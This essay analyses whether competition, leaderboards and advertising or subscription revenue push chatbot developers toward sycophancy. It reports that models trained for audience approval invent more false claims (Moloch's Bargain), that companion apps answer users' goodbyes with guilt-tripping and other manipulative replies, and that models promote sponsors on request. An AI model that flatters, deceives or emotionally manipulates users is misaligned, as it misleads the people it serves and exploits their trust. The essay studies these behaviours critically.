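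The score is in effect a satisfaction rating that a company cannot switch off, and it comes from the voters among whom Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the strongest preference for agreement with mistaken moral claims. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking greatly influences the press, the industry and academic research. A developer that trained its model not to flatter users might therefore fall in a ranking that journalists and customers read, although it is unclear how many users or how much revenue it would lose by dropping a few places.

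Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how far tuning could move a model in LMArena's ranking. Meta had entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which did well. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the version that the public could download. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that this version ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

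The gap between the two versions is good evidence that a developer can train a model to win votes, but it isn't evidence that flattery in particular wins them, since Meta could have customised the length, layout or humour of the model's answers.

### Private tests and what the new rules correct

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies could test many unreleased versions on the site, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also used private tests extensively.

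Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the models are equally good. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models and chance typically moves each score about 6 points up or down. The highest score will, on average, be about 12 points too high.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts that the effect exists but calls it small, around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. LMArena attributes a much larger estimate, of 100 points or more, to a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It also denies favouring large companies, saying that any developer may run private tests if there is capacity. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and LMArena needs developers to keep submitting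 models.

LMArena also argues that helping companies find the best version of a model is a good thing. That is true to the extent that votes measure quality. But if voters like agreement, the winner will tend to be one of the more agreeable versions, as in a company's own A/B test. Fresh votes will confirm its high score, because they correct for luck but not for the voters' preference for agreement.

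Developers can also train on the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions resembling those on the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The experiment does show that a model learns something specific to this kind of test from the data, but not whether it learns to give better answers or to write in a more popular style.

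LMArena changed its rules in May 2025. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score is now "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to list the models it retires and, from July, to publish all the votes behind the public ranking. But companies may still test models privately, and LMArena still sends them their scores and a sample of up to 20 per cent of the votes. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every private score and set a firm limit on private testing, for example three versions at a time. The May rules include neither measure, so a developer can still use the site to find out which of its unreleased models people like best.

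### Evidence from other developers

The Arena findings show that Google, Amazon and Meta sought votes on unreleased models, but not what those companies did with the results in training or what happened to their audiences when a chatbot became more or less agreeable. For xAI, Singh and colleagues report only that its models appeared in comparisons unusually often, which gave the company more data.

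Meta's experiment with hearts comes closer to testing the third premise, because Han and colleagues varied little besides the weight given to user liking. But they did not measure whether users came back.

Anthropic's recent success is a possible counterexample. Nolan writes that businesses favour the company for its coding tools and its reputation for safety, and the Journal report summarised by Bloomberg links OpenAI's missed sales targets in early 2026 to Anthropic's gains in those markets. Calcalist's *Code red* reports that OpenAI then planned to focus more on coding tools and business customers, at the expense of consumers. So a developer can take revenue from OpenAI without having the larger consumer audience. But these sales do not show that a more candid chatbot would keep its users, because companies buying a coding tool can test whether the code works and have little reason to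 care whether the tool compliments them.

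## Whether competition must reward flattery

If a chatbot loses users when it becomes less agreeable, its developer may rely on user signals only because its rivals do. All of them might be glad to stop if the others did too. But flattery might also be profitable for a company with no rivals, in which case competition would not be to blame.

### A game with two developers

A small game with made-up numbers shows the difference between the two possibilities. Two developers, A and B, share 100 users, each worth one unit of profit. Each developer either leans on user signals or holds back, which means giving them little weight in training and release decisions. If both do the same, they get 50 users each. If only one leans, it gets 58 and the other keeps 42. A developer that leans also expects to lose 5 units of profit through consequences of flattery's harm, such as lawsuits or bad publicity.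 The table gives A's profit first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B leans |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 42, 53 |
| **A leans** | 53, 42 | 45, 45 |

A earns more by leaning than by holding back, whatever B does. It earns 53 instead of 50 if B holds back, and 45 instead of 42 if B leans. B faces the same choice, so both lean and earn 45, when they could have earned 50 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

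Leaning gains a developer 8 users whatever its rival does, so the result depends on whether leaning costs more than 8. At a cost of 9, A would earn 49 by leaning instead of 50 by holding back if B held back, and 41 instead of 42 if B leaned. Both developers would therefore hold back, however fiercely they competed.

Harm from flattery deters a developer only to the extent that the developer bears it. Suppose flattery does 20 units of harm, most of it to users and the people around them. A developer that bears a quarter of this loses 5 units and still does better by training its chatbot to flatter. It would have to bear more than 40 per cent, or 8 units, before holding back became the better choice.

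The game also assumes that flattery only moves users from one chatbot to the other. Under that assumption, a single company that owned both chatbots would not lean, because leaning would cost it 10 and bring in no new users. But if flattery also attracted people who would otherwise not use a chatbot, two leaning developers might get 56 users each. Each would then earn 51, more than the 50 it earns when neither leans, and a single owner would lean too. Competition is therefore responsible for the flattery only if flattery is profitable mainly because it takes users from other developers.

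Developers also compete repeatedly, which can make restraint possible. Suppose A holds back until B leans on user signals, and then leans on them permanently. Compared with holding back, leaning gains B 3 in the first round and loses it 5 in every later one. B therefore does better by holding back if it values each round at more than three-eighths of the round before, which requires little patience. However, A has to notice when B leans. Developers don't publish the weight they give to user signals, so a rival can only test the finished chatbot and guess.

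### Flattery without a rival

The economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains flattery without competition between firms. It considers a firm that wants a worker to put effort into finding something out but can judge the result only by a supervisor's opinion. If pay depends on that opinion, the worker has a reason to report what the supervisor already thinks. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay altogether, because honest reports can be worth more than the extra effort such pay produces.

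Much like the supervisor, someone rating a chatbot's advice has little except their own opinion to compare it with. Taking user ratings out of the reward would be the equivalent of giving up incentive pay.

Ewerhart and Schmitz's *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* shows that a firm can instead secure both effort and honesty with a well-designed contract. If that carries over to chatbots, flattery is partly a result of crude rewards, and a developer could keep user ratings and design the rest of the reward to offset the flattery they encourage. OpenAI took a step in that direction when it used a sycophancy score in training GPT-5. Such a reward is much harder to design for advice about a quarrel, where the developer doesn't know the right answer either.

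*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models competition between newspapers whose readers like news that confirms their beliefs. A newspaper can slant a story by choosing which facts to include. When unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent, for example, one newspaper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and another "Turnaround in Sight", each quoting an expert who supports its slant, without printing anything false.

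Let d be what the data show, b what the reader believes and n what the newspaper reports. The reader dislikes slant, with strength c, and dislikes having their beliefs contradicted, with strength k:

satisfaction = value of news − c(n − d)² − k(n − b)² − price

The report that satisfies the reader most is a weighted average of the truth and the belief:

n = (c × d + k × b) / (c + k)

If the two dislikes are equally strong, the best-selling report lies halfway between what the reader believes and what the data show. For example, when a reader believes the economy is growing by 4 per cent and the data show 2, the best-selling story implies growth of 3 per cent.

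A newspaper with no competitors chooses this slant because it can then charge the most. If a second newspaper enters the market and all readers hold the same belief, both papers choose the same slant and the price falls sharply. If readers want only information, so that k is zero, no newspaper slants the news, with or without a rival.

Competition makes slant worse when readers disagree. A single newspaper aims for the middle if its readers' beliefs are not too far apart. Two newspapers move away from each other to avoid competing as hard on price, and in the theory they slant towards positions one and a half times as far from the middle as their most extreme readers. A conscientious person who reads both can still get a fuller picture, since each paper prints the facts that the other leaves out.

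This consolation doesn't extend to chatbots, because a newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, while a chatbot answers each user separately and can lean towards that user's own view. Each user is then like an audience whose members all agree, the case in which competition lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. A second chatbot is also a poor check on the first if both lean the same way. In the theory, somebody who reads two papers with the same slant learns only what the less slanted one prints. A man who asks two chatbots about a row with his brother will probably tell both his own side, although he could learn more by describing the row to the second as his brother would.

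### When users find out the truth

Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005) reached a more hopeful conclusion about competition by assuming a different kind of reader, one who wants the truth but doesn't know which sources are reliable. These readers trust a source more when its reports fit what they already believe, because such reports seem more likely to be right. Newspapers therefore slant their reports to earn that trust, which can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

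An example with made-up numbers shows how this could work for a chatbot. A tenant is 80 per cent sure that her landlord has no right to keep her deposit. She thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good, meaning it always answers such questions correctly, or poor, meaning it is right half the time. If it agrees with her, her confidence that it is good rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62 per cent. If it disagrees, her confidence falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29 per cent.

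Now suppose the landlord does have the right, and a good chatbot has worked this out. If the tenant never learns the truth, the honest answer leaves the chatbot with less than half the reputation that flattery would have earned it. If she learns it, an honest chatbot's reputation rises to 67 per cent and a flattering one's falls to zero. On average, honesty is better for the chatbot's reputation when her chance of finding out is above about one in three.

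Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias where people receive independent evidence of the truth. Competition between separately owned newspapers can help because one paper's report may expose another's bias. Exposure matters much less in Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, which assumes that readers enjoy confirmation of their beliefs for its own sake. The two theories disagree about competition because they make different assumptions about what readers want and whether they will learn the truth.

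Chatbot users seem to favour agreement both because they enjoy it and because they take it as a sign of competence. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice, which suggests that they enjoyed the agreement itself. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants also trusted an agreeable chatbot's competence more, as Gentzkow and Shapiro would expect.

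A developer whose chatbot flatters users risks losing those who want the truth when they find out. The risk is smaller with users who mainly want to feel understood, because discovering the flattery later doesn't take away what they came for.

### Looking for a race

The developers in the game can choose between only two levels of flattery, but real ones can choose any level, and users will presumably find too much of it tiresome. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked for signs that competition was making models increasingly flattering. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026, and counted the arguments for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments for than against, but the imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024.

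They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. For some decisions, people could talk to an ordinary chatbot, based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. For others, they talked to a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's inclination, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely.

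People liked the extra sycophancy slightly less. They rated that version as less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this last difference may be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best.

This is the best available evidence against a race to flatter, but it is less reassuring about where the market has settled. If competition had already pushed every developer to the amount of agreement that users prefer, researchers would find the same pattern of sycophancy everywhere and no trend. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it doesn't show how users would respond if a developer held back. The study with three chatbots did include more candid ones, and they lost. Together, the two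 studies suggest that users prefer some agreement to none but don't want more than they already get. In the game, the 8 users that a developer wins by leaning would shrink in number as both chatbots became more flattering, until leaning further was no longer worthwhile.

Both studies rely on reactions to short conversations, and most people feel less strongly about a hypothetical investment than about a divorce. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested the 102 models with a standard set of instructions, so their results don't show the effects of the memory features and house style that companies add to their own chatbots.

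The experiment also raises some doubt about the size of the harm. Among people who initially leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the ordinary chatbot made decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Most of the 249 experts surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann had expected the reverse. Even a biased adviser can mention facts that people hadn't thought of, and users may partly discount its agreement because they expect it. The more sycophantic version did not bring people closer together, so the flattery canceled out much of the benefit.

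### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training a model to win over an audience affects its honesty. The title refers to competitive success at the expense of safe and truthful behaviour. Two small models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

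The training had three steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article, along with its reasoning.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, commented on both messages and chose one on behalf of each person.
3. The researchers trained the model to produce messages like the one that the majority had chosen. This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, which they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the 20 people's comments, in the hope that it would learn which parts of a message had worked.

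El and Zou used 1,024 examples of each task for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then checked the test messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback, which on average won over the audience slightly better than rejection fine-tuning.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
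|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. Some were small. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which Amazon's description didn't mention, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. Encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts rose from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent for Qwen and from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent for Llama.

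The paper's summary gives these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. Qwen's social media posts got much worse, with false claims in about 49 of 1,024 posts instead of 17. But the 40 per cent rise in Qwen's false sales claims means that fewer than four more pitches in 1,024 contained one. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deception, although the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deception rose by 5.7 per cent.

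El and Zou asked real people to compare pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same share as in the simulation. El and Zou did not repeat this test for the other two tasks.

The harms depended more on who the simulated people were. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education and income instead of biographies. As before, the trained models won more often and produced more misleading sales claims and more populism. But false claims in the campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

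The simulated people also saw only the two messages, not the product description or article they were based on, so the model wasn't penalized for inventing details. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's terms, the simulated people had no chance of learning the truth. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and might punish fabrication, which could reduce the problem.

*Moloch's Bargain* is better evidence that training for approval can reward deception than that competition forces companies to reward it. During training, the two rival messages came from the same model, and a company with no competitors could have trained on the audience's choices in the same way and got the same result. The experiment also measured false claims rather than flattery, so it applies to sycophancy only by analogy.

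### Buyers who can check, and buyers who can choose

Developers have a reason to make chatbots accurate when customers can test the answers, as programmers do when they run a chatbot's code. For most personal advice, the best substitute for testing may be knowing that chatbots flatter. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) examines how much this knowledge helps, using simulated users who reason perfectly from what they are told. Delusional spiralling means growing ever more certain of something false during a conversation. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic, spiralled far less often than users who suspected nothing, though some still did. A moderately sycophantic chatbot could do these informed users more harm than a very sycophantic one, because they quickly saw through the latter and became sceptical.

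Concern for reputation is a similarly incomplete check on flattery. Ridicule of OpenAI's April 2025 update hurt the company, but people can mock only the flattery they notice. A developer that fears embarrassing screenshots will remove extravagant compliments first, and may leave the quiet agreement that users mistake for good judgement.

Some recent theory is more optimistic about choice between AI companies. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that competition can serve a user as well as a perfectly aligned AI would, even if every company has aims of its own. Their condition is that some mix of the companies' aims comes close to the user's interests:

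user's interests ≈ w₁ × (aims of company 1) + w₂ × (aims of company 2) + … + constant

None of the weights w in the average may be negative. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each built to favour a different manufacturer's drugs. Because one manufacturer's gain is another's loss, the biases cancel out in the average. In one version of the theory, the user tries all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best, so each company has to serve her well to be chosen.

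Flattery is a hard case for this result because the companies' biases may not cancel out. If every company wants what is good for the user plus some amount of her approval, any weighted mix of their aims also includes some approval, because the weights can't be negative. For the biases to cancel, at least one company would have to gain from being candid, perhaps because its customers can check the answers. The result would also require the user to choose an AI by how much good it does her, rather than by whether it makes her feel understood.

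*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users with different aims. Competition serves these users under weaker conditions if companies can tailor their AI to each person. But companies can tailor an AI to a user's wish for approval as easily as to their long-term interests.

### An agreement to hold back

Both developers in the game would gain from an agreement to hold back, since each would earn 50 instead of 45. But each could earn 53 by breaking it, so they would need a way to check on each other. In the United States, they would also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

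On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the evidence they cite. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. In July, senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which the two developers in the game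 also face.

The case doesn't involve flattery or user ratings, and its claims are only allegations. But if developers jointly promised to give user ratings less weight, subscribers could similarly complain that the companies had conspired to withhold the friendlier chatbot customers prefer. The developers could reply that a more candid chatbot is a better product, and it is unclear which argument would win.

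According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation. By that standard, any developer is free to give user ratings less weight on its own. The legal difficulty is getting an assurance that its rivals will do the same. Amodei had foreseen this problem for a slowdown, and wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the companies.

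Developers might be able to limit flattery without an agreement if each published comparable sycophancy scores for every new model, so that the others could see whether it was holding back. This would make the patient strategy in the repeated game more practical. A developer would still take some legal risk if it announced that it would hold back only as long as its rivals did, because the lawsuit treats public statements of support as part of the alleged deal.

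## How subscriptions, advertising and companion apps change the incentive

In the game with two developers, every user was worth one unit of profit. A real user's value depends on who pays for their conversations, and the same rise in engagement can raise one user's value to a developer and lower another's.

### What an extra message is worth

Every answer uses computing power, which the developer pays for. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each message costs half a cent to answer and that a subscriber pays $20 a month. Someone who sends 1,000 messages a month then costs $5 and yields $15, while someone who sends 3,000 costs $15 and yields $5. The developer also cares how long people stay, so the useful figure is a user's lifetime value:

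lifetime value = (monthly fee + (a − c) × messages per month) × months of use

Here a is the advertising revenue from each message and c is the cost of answering it. For a subscriber who sees no ads, a is zero. A free user might bring in one cent of advertising revenue per message, which leaves half a cent after the cost of answering.

Suppose a more engaging model leads people to send 3,000 messages a month instead of 1,000, and to stay for 20 months instead of 12.5. The subscriber's lifetime value falls from about $188 to $100, even though they stay longer, while the free user's rises from about $63 to $300. The table also shows the effect of each change alone.

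| Use | $20 subscriber | Free user who sees ads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 messages a month for 12.5 months | $188 | $63 |
| 1,000 messages a month for 20 months | $300 | $100 |
| 3,000 messages a month for 12.5 months | $63 | $188 |
| 3,000 messages a month for 20 months | $100 | $300 |

Subscriptions and advertising both bring in more money when users stay with a chatbot for more months, but extra messages bring in more only with advertising. Subscriptions therefore reward return visits more than time spent, while advertising rewards both.

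This depends on what an answer costs. At a tenth of a cent per message, the subscriber's value would rise from about $238 to $340, because the revenue from the longer stay would exceed the cost of the extra messages. The gain disappears at about a third of a cent per message. Cheaper computing weakens the main financial reason a subscription business has to keep conversations short. Advertising has a threshold too, since extra messages add profit only if a is larger than c.

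The more a free user chats without seeing ads, the more money the developer loses, unless that user later subscribes. ChatGPT's free users saw no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI released HH, the version that brought people back more often, so advertising revenue can't explain that decision. OpenAI's August 2025 statement suggests another commercial reason to care about return visits. If ChatGPT genuinely helps people, OpenAI wrote, they will want it to do more and "decide to subscribe for the long haul".

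### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads on some American users on 9 February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States, but not on the more expensive plans. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

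Revenue also grew quickly, though not as fast as the number of advertisers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate may not last once Christmas shopping ends.

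ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October, so $3 billion a year is about $2.50 per user, or 21 cents a month. The free user in the example brought in at least $10 a month. The average is lower because it includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries without them, and because most people presumably send far fewer than 1,000 messages. OpenAI publishes neither its advertising revenue per message nor its costs, so outsiders can't tell whether an extra message from a free user makes money yet. But the company evidently ties message limits to ads. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports that free users who turn ads off get fewer messages a day.

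Some messages are worth much more than others, since few advertisers will bid to appear under a question about algebra. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. In a test described by Search Engine Land, an ad appeared about once every five questions on the free tier, most often when the question was about travel. But in a larger audit, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran 91 simulated accounts through more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads, or fewer than 3 per 100 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The two tests probably asked different kinds of questions.

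In the audit, accounts that simulated people from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2 per cent for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to a fall of about 64 per cent over a $50,000 difference. The researchers could not say why, and the pattern doesn't prove that OpenAI or its advertisers target poorer people.

OpenAI keeps ads away from the conversations where flattery is likely to do the most harm. It said before the launch that ads would not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics, and OpenAI's *Ad policies* counts grief, loneliness and relationship distress as sensitive contexts. If the filter works, a long talk about a failing marriage earns the company nothing directly. It may still earn money indirectly, because someone who found ChatGPT comforting is more likely to return to it to plan a holiday, where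 ads can appear.

### OpenAI's limits on advertising

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's principles three weeks before the ad tests began. Ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would always be separate and clearly labelled. Advertisers would not see conversations. The company also wrote, under the heading of long-term value, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

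So far, the evidence supports the promise to keep ads separate from answers. Lurie and her colleagues found the ads clearly separate from the text of the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and uses a language model to nominate candidates.

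The promise matters because models will readily promote a sponsor when the company running them asks. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a mild suggestion in the instructions led most of 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. But the paper's own result is that, in twelve models, users could defeat the sponsored recommendation with a short request for a table.

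Advertising can affect a chatbot even when no advertiser influences its answers. Suppose OpenAI tests two models and releases the one that people return to more often. If that model is also more flattering, the company will show more ads because of the flattery, even if its advertising and chatbot systems never exchange data. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* proposes independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that improve ads and those that align the models. These measures would make it harder to build sponsored advice, but a team without access to advertising figures could still choose models by how often people return.

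*Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, argues more broadly that advertising gives the developer a second, richer customer, and that the developer will gradually stop adapting the tool to its users and start shaping its users for advertisers. Other ad-funded products give some reason to expect this, but advertising is one of OpenAI's four sources of revenue, and subscribers who dislike the result can cancel.

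OpenAI's early evidence on the effect of ads is thin. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but gave no figures. Trust is also hard to interpret here, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the agreeable chatbot more. A model that became more flattering after the ads arrived might therefore have scored better.

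### Meta sells ads elsewhere, and Anthropic sells none

A company can earn advertising money from chats that contain no ads. Meta has announced that it will use people's text and voice conversations with its AI tools to target ads on its social networks, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). The policy does not cover users in Britain, the European Union or South Korea, and Meta says it won't use conversations about topics such as health, political views or sexual orientation. The paper notes that it is unclear how Meta will identify those topics.

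Messages are valuable to Meta for what they reveal about the user. If a user mentions that she is expecting a baby, advertisers can use that information, but a long exchange of jokes is probably of little use to them. Meta therefore gains more from disclosure than from long conversations. People may well disclose more to a chatbot that seems to like them, although nobody has shown that Meta trains its models to encourage disclosure in this way.

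Anthropic has ruled out advertising in Claude, at least for now. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of somebody who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look for the most likely cause, such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to get people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, neither of which necessarily means Claude helped them.

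Going without ads removes a reason to prolong conversations, but a company that depends on renewals still has a reason to please its users. Anthropic says its revenue comes from business contracts and paid subscriptions. A subscriber who stops coming back will eventually stop paying. In the example, keeping a subscriber for 20 months instead of 12.5, with no increase in messages, was worth $112.

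Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, since its largest rival was introducing ads. It has left itself room to change course, saying it will be open about why if it ever needs to revisit the decision.

### Companion apps and the farewell study

Companion app companies sell the user's attachment, which is a side effect of a general assistant. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) mentions this episode and examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave.

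A goodbye is useful to an app because it shows when a user is about to leave. In records from three chatbots, researchers found that people said goodbye in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was more than half. The researchers then tested six popular apps by using GPT-4o to simulate a user, exchange four messages with a companion and send a goodbye. They ran this test 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or by ignoring the goodbye.

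| App | Manipulative replies | Sources of revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Paid extras and ads |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Paid extras and ads |
| Replika | 31.0% | Paid extras |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | Paid extras |
| Chai | 13.5% | Paid extras and ads |
| Flourish | 0% | No ads or paid extras |

The average for the first five is 37.4 per cent. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that Flourish did better because its makers designed it for well-being instead of retention. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, which commits itself to a social purpose as well as to profit. But one app is weak evidence, and among the other five the revenue model predicts the rate poorly. The two apps with the highest rates carry ads, but so does Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five.

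Chai has also published experiments in which it trained reward models on user engagement. Its fairly low rate of manipulation suggests that much of the manipulation in other apps has another source. Character.AI's users write many of its characters themselves, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably sulk when the user leaves. The study recorded what the chatbots wrote, not how the companies had trained them, so it can't show whether the manipulation came from deliberate design, engagement training or ordinary role-play.

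The researchers next tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows results from both experiments.

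| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. They stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because the more forceful replies made them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among those who wrote again after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation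 as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

Under the assumptions in the earlier revenue example, making users feel guilty for leaving is a poor strategy even for an app funded by ads. The reply "I exist solely for you" produced about 0.7 extra messages. At half a cent of ad revenue per message, that earns a third of a cent per goodbye, or roughly 10 cents a month from someone who says goodbye every day. If the reply drives the user away one month sooner, the app loses $5 or more.

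The promise of one more thing, by contrast, would bring in about 50 cents a month by the same estimate, and it did not make people more inclined to quit. For an app funded by flat subscriptions, the same extra messages would cost 50 cents instead. Advertising therefore encourages the tactic that users object to least, while flat subscriptions discourage it.

These results have limits. Participants were paid and left when instructed. Each received the trick only once, and someone who hears "one more thing" every night may tire of it. Participants also rated an imaginary app, which is different from deciding whether to cancel a real one.

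ChatGPT's teasers were a milder version of the same habit. OpenAI trimmed them from GPT-5.3's answers in mid-March 2026, about five weeks after the ads began, so any advertising incentive to keep them was not strong enough to prevent the change.

### Customers who can check the work

Businesses often pay for AI by the amount they use. If a software company pays one cent for each message that costs the developer half a cent to answer, tripling the messages triples the developer's monthly profit, just as it does with a free user who sees ads. But the software company gets a bill, while the free user spends time on extra messages and gets no record of how much. If a model pads its answers or asks needless questions, the company can see the cost, compare it with the working code it received and try a rival.

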